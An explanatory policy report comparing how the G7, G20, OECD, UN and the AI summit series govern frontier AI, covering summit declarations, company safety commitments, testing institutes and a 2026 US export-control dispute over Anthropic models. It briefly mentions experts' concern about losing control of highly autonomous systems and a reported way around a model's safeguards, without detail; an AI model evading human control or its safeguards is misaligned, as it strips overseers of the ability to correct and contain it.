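# Governing frontier AI among rival powers: the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations

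## Which international bodies could govern frontier AI, and what would they have to do?

Frontier AI usually means general-purpose AI systems that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence. A single general-purpose system can write software, answer a medical question or translate a letter, although its developer didn't build it specifically for any of these tasks. As the technology improves, newer systems surpass older ones, so a model at the frontier in 2024 is no longer there today. A few private companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, build these systems, and people in most countries use them.

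Since 2023 most international agreements on frontier AI have come from leaders' meetings. The best known are the summits of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, and the G20, which also includes the large emerging economies. A separate series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in Britain. These meetings have no staff or legal powers, and the host changes each time. Governments therefore have to decide whether permanent organisations, chiefly the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the United Nations (UN), should take responsibility for what the meetings produce. That depends on what work needs doing and who must agree to it.

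### Why the risks cross borders

An AI accident can happen far from the developer. Between 7 and 9 million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak Tigrinya. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), in which 40 experts assess the evidence for the UN's members, reports that machine translation into Tigrinya has turned smallpox into syphilis, and intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. A hospital that relies on a foreign translation tool has to wait for a foreign company to correct it. These accidents are small in scale, and the experts worry more that developers lack reliable ways to keep control of highly autonomous systems.

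Misuse crosses borders because most of the world runs the same software. In the spring of 2026 Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. The flaw allowed an attacker to crash a machine remotely with two malformed packets of data. Mythos also found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a video-processing program used worldwide, in code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Defenders can use such discoveries to repair software, but a criminal in one country could use them to attack machines in any other. Mythos demonstrated this capability but is not evidence of an actual attack, because Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations.

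Competitive pressure affects governments as well as companies. In 2023 China adopted strict rules for generative AI. Klein and Patrick (2024), in *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence*, report that Chinese officials soon relaxed some of their AI rules and their enforcement, for fear of holding back industry and the country's competitiveness. Many of those rules concerned political content, so the episode is weak evidence about safety rules. But any rule that slows companies at home helps their rivals abroad. The United Nations panel describes the likely result as a "race to the bottom" and thinks shared standards could prevent it.

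### Where the computing power is, and whose consent matters

Frontier models need very large numbers of specialised chips, so the location of the chips roughly indicates who can build the models. According to the United Nations panel, in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power of the 500 largest known AI supercomputers, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, found the same American and Chinese shares in a dataset of about 500 systems. They estimate that the dataset covers only 10–20% of the world's capacity, but they believe the distribution is broadly representative. They also note that because companies rent out computing power over the internet, a machine's location does not determine who uses it.

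A newer estimate uses customs records instead of lists of supercomputers. According to *Geopolitics of AI*, a data collection from the research institute Epoch AI, 72% of AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including Chinese-made chips. The Chinese figure is less certain because smuggled chips may account for roughly a third of the country's total. Ownership is even more concentrated, with five American companies holding an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

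By the UN panel's figures, an agreement that included neither the United States nor China would leave out about nine-tenths of the large machines, and one that excluded only the United States would leave out three-quarters. Any rule about how companies develop frontier models therefore needs American and Chinese consent, and in practice it needs the companies' cooperation too.

Other states may still have leverage. The Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC each dominate a step in the supply chain that American and Chinese developers both need. America's share of computing power overstates its lead in models. The United Nations panel counts 59 notable AI models from American institutions in 2025, 35 from Chinese ones and 13 from everywhere else, so China produced about a third of them with about a seventh of the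 computing power.

### Five jobs for an international system

Researchers have drawn up several lists of what international bodies might do about AI. Maas and Villalobos (2023), in *International AI Institutions*, sorted 49 proposals for new institutions into seven models, from scientific panels to joint laboratories. Klein and Patrick list four functions. The lists overlap considerably, and five jobs cover most of what they propose.

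1. Assess the science. Someone has to establish what the systems can do and what harm they may cause, in a form that rival governments accept. The usual model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which informs governments without telling them what to do. Critics of the analogy, whom Maas and Villalobos cite, reply that nearly two decades of international assessments preceded the IPCC, and that climate scientists have rich data, whereas researchers on digital technology often cannot get access to it.

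2. Agree norms. States have to settle what developers and governments ought to do. The danger is a text that everyone can sign because each signatory reads it differently. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, recall a 2019 study of 84 sets of ethics guidelines, whose authors found wide disagreement beneath a handful of shared principles.

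3. Collect reports and check compliance. A company can describe its own safety work in a questionnaire. Verification, meaning that another party confirms the answers, is much harder and may require access to models, records or data centres. At present government experts mainly see the test data that developers choose to share, as the United Nations panel notes.

4. Respond to emergencies. If a model helped someone to attack hospitals in twenty countries, governments would need to know whom to call. They would have to exchange technical details within hours, and perhaps repair software or withdraw a model together. After the Mythos discoveries it was developers, together with large technology and financial firms, that organised the defensive work.

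5. Widen access. Most countries lack the chips, the skilled people and the local-language data to benefit fully from AI or to examine it for themselves. There is a case from fairness for helping them, and also a practical one, since a state has little reason to help police a technology that it can barely use. The United Nations panel cites a count of 118 countries, most of them in the global South, that take no part in the major discussions on AI governance.

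Scientific assessment and norm-setting require experts and patient negotiators. Checking compliance and handling emergencies require access to companies and some authority over them, which governments seldom give an outside body. Widening access to AI requires money. A system that produced excellent reports and principles could still leave most of these jobs undone.

### Forums, standing organisations and legal force

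A forum is a recurring meeting of governments with no founding treaty or permanent staff. A standing organisation has a founding treaty, members, a budget and employees. Maas and Villalobos make much the same distinction between formal bodies such as the World Health Organization and informal ones such as the G7 and G20. They add that small clubs can often move faster because their members already agree on a lot. But a forum's new host may drop the subject the following year, whereas an organisation's staff can send out the same questionnaire again and compare the answers.

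Agreements also differ in legal force. Soft law consists of principles, codes and declarations that create expectations but no legal duty. A treaty binds the states that ratify it, meaning those that formally accept its obligations. The OECD's 2019 Recommendation on AI is soft law, even though the OECD is a treaty-based organisation. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) explains that the Recommendation politically commits governments to make their best efforts, and that it addresses governments rather than companies.

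The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, instead opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. By March 2026 the European Union and 18 countries had signed it and, according to the same researchers, none had ratified it. A treaty can therefore have less practical effect than a good voluntary code for years.

| Body | Members | United States, China, India | How it takes decisions | Staff | Legal powers |
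|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G7 | Seven states; the European Union also takes part | United States only | Consensus | No permanent staff; the host government runs the meetings | None |
| G20 | 19 states, the European Union and the African Union | All three | Consensus | No permanent staff; the host government runs the meetings | None |
| OECD | 38 states | United States only | Mutual agreement; a member that abstains does not block the others | Permanent secretariat in Paris | Can adopt decisions that bind its members; its AI principles are a non-binding recommendation |
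| UN | 193 states | All three | General Assembly: majority vote, two-thirds on important questions, often consensus. Security Council: nine of 15 votes and no veto | Permanent Secretariat, with headquarters in New York | General Assembly resolutions on AI are recommendations; the Security Council can bind all members |

Of these bodies, only the G20 and the UN include the United States, China and India. The OECD has the staff for technical work, but neither China nor India is a member. A G7 host can invite non-members, as France invited India to the Évian summit in June 2026 (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*), but an invitation does not make them members. The UN Security Council has the strongest legal power in the table, but the United States and China each hold a veto there, so none of the four bodies can bind either country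 on frontier AI against its will.

### Why scholars expect several overlapping institutions

In multipolar governance, several centres of power make and uphold the rules, and none can impose its rules on the rest. The power to make rules is more widely spread than computing power, which alone would suggest a world of one or two poles. The European Union has few frontier developers, yet its AI Act applies to foreign companies whose systems affect people in the EU. Companies also have power because, according to Chesterman's *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), states control markets, infrastructure and the firms themselves, but a small number of firms decide what to build, how fast, and when to release it.

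Political scientists call a set of overlapping institutions with no hierarchy among them a "regime complex". Climate policy is the standard example, with its treaties, scientific panel, funds, development banks and coalitions of cities. Klein and Patrick give three reasons to expect the same for AI. First, the work is varied enough that it makes sense to divide it among several bodies. Second, these bodies can have different memberships, so a few capable states can move ahead on one problem while everyone joins in on another. Third, they can make progress without a treaty, and governments will not be able to conclude one soon on many AI questions. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026) makes a similar case from finance and food safety, which are also governed without a single central authority.

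This description has held up well. An earlier study that Guey and colleagues build on coded more than a hundred institutions concerned with AI and found no hierarchy among them and only weak differences in function. The weak differences are a problem for the argument from division of labour, because many bodies may be doing the same one or two jobs. Membership is also uneven. Chesterman, who worked as a researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, cites its 2024 estimate that only the seven G7 states belonged to all seven of the most important initiatives, while about a hundred states belonged to none.

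Klein and Patrick concede two drawbacks. Gaps and duplication go uncorrected because nobody is in charge, and a state that dislikes one body can turn to another or found a rival. Guey and colleagues think China has begun founding a rival, which they call "competitive regime creation", by proposing a new AI organisation in Shanghai.

A more basic objection is that overlapping institutions may work only for some kinds of AI. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) argues that they suit commercial AI, where standards bodies, regulators and company boards adjust to one another, but fail for AI as a strategic asset, where the United States restricts exports of chips and China tries to make its own. The distinction is useful, though hard to apply to a product like Mythos, which is both commercial software and a matter of national security. If the objection is right, overlapping institutions could agree on norms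 and widen access, but could do little to establish verification between the two leading powers. A single world regulator would face the same obstacle, and the United States and China would first have to agree to create it. Chesterman observes that major changes in international institutions have usually followed a catastrophe, as the UN followed the Second World War.

### Existing bodies and new ones

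Natorski (2025), in *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes existing bodies that added AI to their agendas from new frameworks that governments created for AI. The existing bodies include the G7, the OECD, the Council of Europe and the UN General Assembly. The new frameworks include the AI summits and the Global Partnership on AI, a group of mostly advanced economies that began work in 2020.

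An existing organisation has staff, a budget and settled procedures, but its membership was chosen decades ago for other purposes. The founders of a new body can invite exactly the states they want, but they have to find the money and agree on what the body is for. The Global Partnership grew to 29 members, but Natorski lists an uncertain budget, an unclear mandate and the dominance of France and Canada as problems. In 2024 the Partnership decided to integrate more closely with the OECD's work on AI.

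Governments have kept control of decisions in both old and new bodies. Companies, academics and campaigners attend the conferences and comment on drafts, but according to Natorski, states set the agenda, negotiate the final text and are responsible for carrying it out. At the most sensitive stage of negotiations on the Council of Europe's treaty, the negotiators excluded outside observers at the request of the United States, which did not want states' positions made public.

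## What have the AI summits and the G7 produced, and what became of it?

The AI summit series began with Britain's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. It continued with a summit in Seoul in May 2024, France's AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025 and India's AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The range of subjects grew as the names changed. The G7 is much older, and its leaders first made commitments on AI in 2018. Neither the summits nor the G7 have permanent staff, so others have to follow up on what they agree.

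### What each summit produced

Governments issued at least one declaration at every summit. The UK government (2023) announced that 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union had agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. The table's figures for Seoul come from the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and those for Paris come from Kirton (2025), in *G7 AI Governance*. The AI Impact Summit (2026) listed the New Delhi endorsers beneath its declaration.

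| Summit | Result | Who agreed to it | What it promised | Who looks after it now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries and the EU | Closer cooperation on the risks of frontier AI | The signatory governments |
| Bletchley, 2023 | Testing before release | Several AI companies | Access to their models for Britain's AI Safety Institute | The institute, now called the AI Security Institute |
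| Bletchley, 2023 | International AI Safety Report | The governments present | A scientific assessment of advanced AI | The report's chair, with a panel of government nominees |
| Seoul, 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments | 16 companies, later 20 | Published safety frameworks, and no release of models whose risks stay too high | Each company |
| Seoul, 2024 | Seoul Declaration | Ten countries and the EU | A shared view of AI's opportunities and risks | The signatory governments |
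| Seoul, 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries and the EU | Shared thresholds for severe risks | The signatory governments |
| Paris, 2025 | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI | 62 countries, the EU and the African Union, but not the United States or Britain | General aims for inclusive and sustainable AI | The signatory governments |
| New Delhi, 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | 87 countries, the EU and a UN agricultural fund | Voluntary cooperation on access, skills, science and energy use | The signatory governments |

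All of this is soft law, so its value depends on whether the signatories do what they promised.

### How well companies and governments kept their promises

The companies' commitments at Seoul are the easiest to check because they are the most specific. According to the UK government, each company agreed to publish a framework explaining how it measured the risks of its frontier models and the threshold at which it considered those risks intolerable. It also agreed not to develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that threshold. The companies had until the Paris summit to set their thresholds.

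*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reports that four companies joined the original sixteen and that twelve of the twenty had published frameworks. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu AI from China, Mistral AI from France, Inflection AI from the United States, and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. IBM and Samsung had published related documents that METR did not count as full frameworks. These counts are from early 2025, and some of the remaining companies may have published frameworks since.

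Just over half the signatories kept the simplest part of the promise, and no Chinese signatory had done so by then. That weakens one of the main attractions of the Seoul agreement, the participation of both Chinese and American companies, which the law firm Freshfields had called particularly significant.

Publishing a framework is also much easier than following it. Each company chooses its own threshold and judges whether its model has crossed it, so a company that set its threshold high enough could release almost anything and still comply. A Federation of American Scientists critique, included in METR's list, found some thresholds too vague and some safeguards not cautious enough.

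In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, 27 nations promised to develop shared thresholds, including for models that might help someone build biological or chemical weapons. Common thresholds would stop developers from choosing whatever limits suited their next products. Two summits later, the New Delhi Declaration contained no threshold and did not mention frontier AI or severe risks.

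The New Delhi text has the broadest support of any summit declaration. The United States and Britain, which had refused the Paris statement a year earlier, endorsed it, as did China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. They could agree because the text commits them to so little. The signatories "take note" of a series of voluntary projects, such as a collection of security tools and a network of scientific institutions. On security, they recognise the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures". Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) described the week as strong on investment and thin on binding commitments. The declaration at least addresses the main concern of countries that want affordable access to AI, but it does little for anyone who hoped to build on Bletchley.

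### The safety report and the testing institutes

Two products of the early summits have continued under every later host. One is the International AI Safety Report, which reviews the scientific evidence on what general-purpose AI can do, what risks it creates and how developers can reduce them. The governments at Bletchley commissioned it and asked the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead it. An interim version appeared in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

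More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026), under Bengio's direction and with full discretion over its content. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one representative to an advisory panel. Governments can therefore advise the writers but cannot remove findings they dislike. This independence also means that no government has to accept the conclusions.

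The report does seem to have influenced how officials and experts talk about risk. Tanner and colleagues summarise a private discussion among specialists in July 2026. Some participants saw international bodies converging on the same list of risks, and gave part of the credit to Bengio's report and the UN panel's, which share many concerns. The two reports are not entirely independent, because Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel.

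The other lasting product is a set of government institutes that test advanced models. Britain launched its AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley summit, and other countries followed. Governments agreed at Seoul to link the institutes in a network, which is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Several of these bodies have dropped the word "safety" from their names. The British institute is now the AI Security Institute, and the American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

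Testing has continued. CAISI reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024 to evaluate models before release. According to Tanner and colleagues, it announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. These agreements are better evidence of follow-through than any of the declarations, because the largest American developers now deal with a government tester. But they are voluntary, and each institute answers to its own government. The network can help its members compare methods but cannot make a company hand over a model.

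### Why the G7 agrees quickly, and whom it leaves out

The G7 needs the consent of seven governments and the European Union, which know one another well. Shamir and Khullar (2025), in *The G7 Summit Missed an Opportunity for Progress on Global AI Governance*, point out that its members include leading developers and users of AI and already cooperate on security. In Kirton's view (2026, *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*), all the leaders, including President Trump, also want to stop China from winning the AI race. G7 leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process in May 2023, and it produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers by the end of that year.

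A G7 agreement would cover American developers but not Chinese ones, so American companies could object that it put them at a disadvantage. Bitter (2026), in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7*, thinks the exclusion of China casts doubt on the G7's claim to universal legitimacy. The exclusion is also difficult to correct, because fear of China helps the members agree, and inviting China would remove that reason for cooperation.

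A guest can take part in a summit's discussions without accepting responsibility for the result. At Évian in 2026, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea were the only guests to back the statement that dealt with frontier AI. India, also a guest, supported the leaders' call on children's safety online but did not back that statement.

Kirton belongs to a University of Toronto research group that tracks whether G7 members keep their promises to each other, and his 2025 paper reports average compliance of 92% on AI. The figure rests on only four commitments, one from each of four summits. The commitment assessed from 2018 concerned retraining workers, and the one from 2019 was a promise to "continue to explore" ways of advancing the G7's work. Kirton later reported 74% compliance with the AI and quantum computing commitments of 2018 and 2025, and 91% with the digital commitments of 2025 alone. These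 scores suggest that G7 governments usually act on modest promises, but they are poor evidence that the G7 has made frontier AI safer.

### Kananaskis and Évian

By the time the G7 leaders met at Kananaskis in Canada in June 2025, their attention had moved to economic growth. Their statement on AI promoted faster adoption by governments and small businesses. Kirton counts 47 commitments in it and finds that only about one in six recognised any risk. Shamir and Khullar report that the discussions mostly left out the governance of the most capable models. The nearest thing to progress they mention is a partnership between the British and Canadian safety institutes, which the two governments arranged between themselves.

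Frontier AI returned to the G7 leaders' agenda at the Évian summit in France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. About a dozen technology executives, including Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, joined a working lunch on the last day. G7 leaders had held a formal session with business figures only once before, when they met internet executives at Deauville in 2011.

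Little of that attention reached the written agreements. The G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026) has one paragraph on the subject. The leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the effects of AI on finance, productivity and jobs. They also asked an existing group of cyber experts to share more information about frontier models "as appropriate", and encouraged cybersecurity agencies to talk to one another. These requests are sensible after the Mythos discoveries, but they don't cover testing before release or what governments would do if a developer lost control of a system.

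The leaders also did not mention the Hiroshima AI Process. Their digital ministers had reaffirmed their support for it only weeks before, according to CADE's *G7 ministers back AI openness, synthetic content detection*. The omission shows that the G7's best-known work on AI mattered little to the leaders that week, but it does not end the process.

Bitter is more generous, crediting the leaders with agreeing to impartial evaluations and common standards for assessing AI models. Those words come from the G7 call on children's safety and refer to research into the effects of AI on minors, so they aren't an agreement to test frontier models for other dangers.

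### The dispute over access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, three days before the summit opened, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order showed US allies how much they depended on the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that it applied to foreigners "whether inside or outside the United States". To be sure of complying, Anthropic shut off both models for all customers, including Americans. Its older models remained available.

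The department relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive goods and technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig said this was the first known use of those powers in this way. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might exploit the models, according to a Reuters report cited in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'* (Kim, 2026). Anthropic believed that officials were worried about a way to get around the safeguards on Fable 5. It called the problem narrow and said the government had not given it detailed written evidence.

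The order made no exception for allies. Andrea Renda, an AI policy specialist at the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 members were "quite annoyed and upset". At Évian they looked for a way round the ban. Reuters' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) cites three diplomats who described a plan to restore access for a limited number of "trusted partners", which could be countries or companies. These partners would use the models to strengthen their defences against cyberattacks. The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies* reports that much of the discussion took place with Lutnick around the opening dinner.

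The allies argued for different things. President Macron of France appealed to American self-interest, warning that nobody would buy American AI if they feared that Washington could cut it off at any moment (Stargardter, *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*, 2026). Chancellor Merz of Germany told reporters that the technology's potential "should be available for all countries", a much wider aim than a list of trusted partners (The National, *G7 pitches trusted partnership to AI chiefs*, 2026).

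Macron left Évian expecting progress within weeks, and the ban ended soon afterwards. On 30 June Lutnick told Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence to export either model, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). The restrictions had lasted 18 days. Anthropic had been negotiating with the Commerce Department separately, so it's hard to know whether the allies' complaints made much difference. The decision lifted the restrictions for everyone but gave trusted partners no right to access, so if Washington reimposed the ban, the other members would again have to ask for an exception.

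The G7 has a serious weakness as a place to govern frontier AI. Its members have broadly similar interests in relation to China, but very different amounts of power over the technology. The G7 gave six governments a quick way to complain to the seventh, but it had not given them any warning. Bitter observes that some of them are now paying for more independence, for example through the EU's InvestAI programme.

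### The companies' offer on standards

At the Évian lunch, the executives proposed a larger role for themselves and for international standards. They did not want to face different rules in every country. Hassabis suggested a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, which draws on anonymous sources who spoke to CNBC, describes Amodei's proposal for a coalition. Under his proposal, members would get structured access to frontier models, exclude China from their trade in chips and components, and cooperate on dangers such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead such a coalition.

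Altman proposed something closer to a global institution. OpenAI described a forum that would set "globally accepted standards for testing", provide impartial analysis of risks and give nations a place to cooperate. Altman also told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." The lunch ended without a binding commitment.

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the American communications regulator, thinks governments should accept the offer but change it. In Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), he distinguishes technical standards, which ensure that products work together, from standards for how companies behave. He argues that settling only the technical questions would solve the industry's problem and let governments pretend they had solved the public's. He therefore wants governments and civil society to help write the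 standards, and compliance to be compulsory. His precedent is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 created in 1989 to fight money laundering. Countries that ignored its standards risked being blacklisted.

Wheeler is right that a company can walk away from a voluntary standard when it becomes expensive, but his proposal has two difficulties. First, the behaviour he discusses is mostly commercial, such as whether powerful firms give smaller developers access to computing power, so someone would still have to write the standards for dangerous capabilities. Second, enforcement against most frontier developers would depend on the United States. Ten days before it imposed restrictions to keep Anthropic's models from foreigners, the US government set up a voluntary scheme for early access to new models and, as Tanner and colleagues report, expressly ruled out requiring a licence before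 release.

### Does momentum fade when the host changes?

Judging by Kirton's figures, a change of G7 host can end an initiative on AI or start one. Canada's 2018 summit produced 24 commitments on AI and the next four summits produced two in total, which seems to support the common complaint that each new host drops the last one's work. But Japan's summit produced six in 2023, after ChatGPT had made the technology famous, and Italy's produced 25 the following year.

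The choice of host doesn't explain why safety lost ground either. Canada hosted in both 2018 and 2025, and Trump attended both summits, but the share of commitments dealing with risks fell from 21 of 24 to about one in six. Shamir and Khullar see a wider political turn towards innovation and national competition, and note that the EU withdrew a proposed law on AI liability in 2025. A permanent secretariat would have worked under the same governments and might not have changed their priorities.

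Some scholars regard the summits' lack of structure as an advantage. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) credits the early summits with keeping a regular rhythm without a formal framework. At Seoul, for instance, governments got companies to promise risk frameworks and used the Paris summit as the deadline. A treaty organisation would probably have spent those months discussing its mandate. But the paper also warns that the model relies heavily on the host's ability to organise quickly and win commitments, and that later hosts may know less about advanced AI than Britain and South Korea did. It was written in January 2025, after only the two most focused summits, and the Paris and New Delhi summits have since strengthened its warning.

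The fate of the individual results supports a narrower version of the complaint. The safety report has a chair and a panel, the institutes have their governments' backing, and each company is responsible for its own framework. All three continued after a change of host, although the companies' record is patchy. No one had comparable responsibility for the shared risk thresholds, and they were missing from the New Delhi text. There are too few cases to be sure, but they suggest that informal meetings can start work quickly and need someone else to continue it.

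The next AI summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to digitalswitzerland's *Geneva AI Summit Scheduled for June 21 and 22, 2027* (2026). To make the handover smoother, Switzerland prepared its bid closely with India and secured the money before the New Delhi summit began, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *AI Summit 2027* (2026). It is also working with the United Arab Emirates, the host for 2028. The summit's subject will still change again. In BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host*, President Guy Parmelin says he wants to concentrate on international law and urges smaller nations to organise so that a few major powers do not control the rules. The United States takes over the G7 presidency in 2027.

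## What can the G20 do with the United States, China and Europe at one table?

The G20 began in 1999 as a meeting of finance ministers, and national leaders have attended since 2008. Unlike the G7, it includes China and India, and it is small enough for the leaders to talk around one table, which the UN is not. The group can adopt a text only if American and Chinese negotiators both accept it. In September 2026 they accepted several pages on AI, but those pages do not address the particular dangers of frontier systems.

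### How the G20 reaches agreement

A different member holds the G20 presidency each year. The host government chooses the priorities, chairs the meetings and circulates the first drafts. Sherpas, senior officials who each negotiate for one leader, then do most of the bargaining and settle most of the leaders' declaration before the leaders arrive. Ministers for subjects such as digital policy agree their own statements, while finance ministers and central bankers work separately.

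The G20 has no secretariat, so no permanent staff track what becomes of each year's declaration. The previous, current and next hosts form a "troika" to ease the handover, but this works only if they are on reasonable terms. In November 2025, President Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa, then the host, to the 2026 summit in Miami.

The G20 adopts texts by consensus rather than by vote, so in practice the United States and China can each block one. Recently, though, the G20 has sometimes gone ahead without full agreement. The United States boycotted the Johannesburg summit of November 2025 because it disliked the treatment of climate and development, according to SAIIA's *The UK Should Be the G20's Bridge Builder*. South Africa insisted that the text "cannot be renegotiated", and the other members adopted it anyway. In September 2026 China accepted only part of a statement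 by the G20's finance ministers. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China objected to wording about trade imbalances and debt.

These exceptions keep the meetings going, but they are less useful for governing frontier AI. A development programme can start without American support. If the United States rejected a rule on frontier models, however, the rule would not cover most of the computing power those models run on.

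The G20 can't compel even the members that agree. Its wording still has some influence because governments cite it when they act at home, as Stan (2026) points out in *US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI*. The leaders also discuss trade, finance and security at the same meeting, so they could offer one another concessions that AI officials could not. The G20's AI texts so far show little sign of such a bargain.

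### From Osaka to Johannesburg

At Osaka in 2019, G20 leaders endorsed the group's first agreement devoted to AI, a set of non-binding principles drawn from the OECD's. The table draws its earlier entries from the history in Raina and Batra's *2023 G20 New Delhi Summit Final Compliance Report* (2024) and its later ones from the G20's subsequent declarations.

| Year | Host | What members agreed on AI |
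|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Japan | The G20 AI Principles, which cover fairness, transparency, safety and accountability |
| 2020 | Saudi Arabia | Examples of national policies for putting the principles into practice |
| 2021 | Italy | Help for small businesses and start-ups that want to adopt AI |
| 2023 | India | More discussion of international governance, and a "pro-innovation" approach to regulation that also considers risks |
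| 2024 | Brazil | AI for inclusive development and the reduction of inequality |
| 2025 | South Africa | Five commitments on AI among 195 in the leaders' declaration, with the United States absent |
| 2026 | United States | Principles for encouraging new technology, and plans to train workers |

The host's interests largely determine what the G20 discusses. Under Brazil's presidency, the digital ministers issued a declaration at Maceió that presented AI as a way to reduce inequality (G20, 2024). Two years later, the word "inequality" did not appear in the ministerial statement negotiated under the American presidency.

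A new G20 host can ignore an old text more easily than it can remove it. The ministers who met in the United States in 2026 acknowledged the 2019 principles, including by implication the one on safety. But they weakened the leaders' 2023 promise to "further discussions on international governance for AI". They called for national sovereignty over the rules "while allowing for engagement in international discussions", which permits those discussions without promising to advance them.

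A large member can miss a year of the G20 and still reshape the agenda when its turn to chair comes, as the United States did after its absence from Johannesburg. The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* argued that the summit's declaration showed cooperation could not wait for everyone, and that the United States risked being left out. But within ten months, American officials were chairing the G20's talks on technology.

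Turobov (2025), writing for Cambridge's Bennett School, takes a more hopeful view of the G20's record. He analysed 71 official G20 documents from 2016 to 2024 and found that the language of competition, race and rivalry never appeared where they dealt with AI governance. In his view, the G20 had quietly built up cooperation while commentators described an arms race. This is good evidence that the United States and China can work on a common text, but much weaker evidence about their behaviour, because any member can strike out a sentence that accuses it of racing. *The G20 and Global AI Governance*, a 2024 paper from IE University in Spain, looked beyond official declarations and found that efforts to govern AI were disjointed and highly politicised.

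### How a vague promise earned full marks

The G20 Research Group at the University of Toronto, the counterpart of the group that scores the G7, checked whether members had kept one AI promise their leaders made in New Delhi, to "promote international cooperation and further discussions on international governance for AI". Raina and Batra's report gives all 20 members it assessed a score of 100%.

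The analysts looked at what each member did between 11 September 2023 and 10 October 2024, and gave it one of three scores:

- +1 if it acted to promote international cooperation and also to further discussions on governance;
- 0 if it promoted cooperation but did nothing for the discussions;
- −1 if it did neither.

They then averaged the scores and converted the average to a percentage, so that −1 became 0%, 0 became 50% and +1 became 100%. Suppose eight of the twenty members had done both things, eight had only promoted cooperation and four had done neither. The average would be (8 − 4) ÷ 20, or 0.2, and the published figure would be 60%, although fewer than half the members had kept the whole promise.

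In this case the definitions made failure very unlikely. A member could "promote" something by supporting an existing effort, and even a verbal reaffirmation could count as promoting cooperation. The analysts also treated work on governance as one kind of cooperation, so a single suitable action could satisfy both halves of the promise and earn the full score.

Argentina's entry shows how little a member had to do to qualify. Its qualifying actions included a seminar on web accessibility and AI, organised with a regional telecommunications body, and a conference on AI and digital sovereignty in South America. The analysts also cited a UN General Assembly resolution on AI from March 2024, which every other G20 member could cite too because the Assembly adopted it by consensus.

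The analysts applied their rules openly, and the rules fit the leaders' wording. The problem is the wording of the New Delhi promise, which gave "mitigate risks" as one of its purposes but let a member comply fully without making any AI system safer. If the leaders had instead promised that developers would report serious incidents within three days, the analysts could have counted late reports, and some members would probably have scored badly.

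### What ministers accepted at Chapel Hill

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House science and technology adviser Michael Kratsios hosted G20 ministers at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia attended in person, and Elon Musk joined by video. At the end Lutnick announced that "all 20 countries" had agreed, according to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026). The documents were issued only on behalf of the ministers "who assembled in Chapel Hill" and do not list them.

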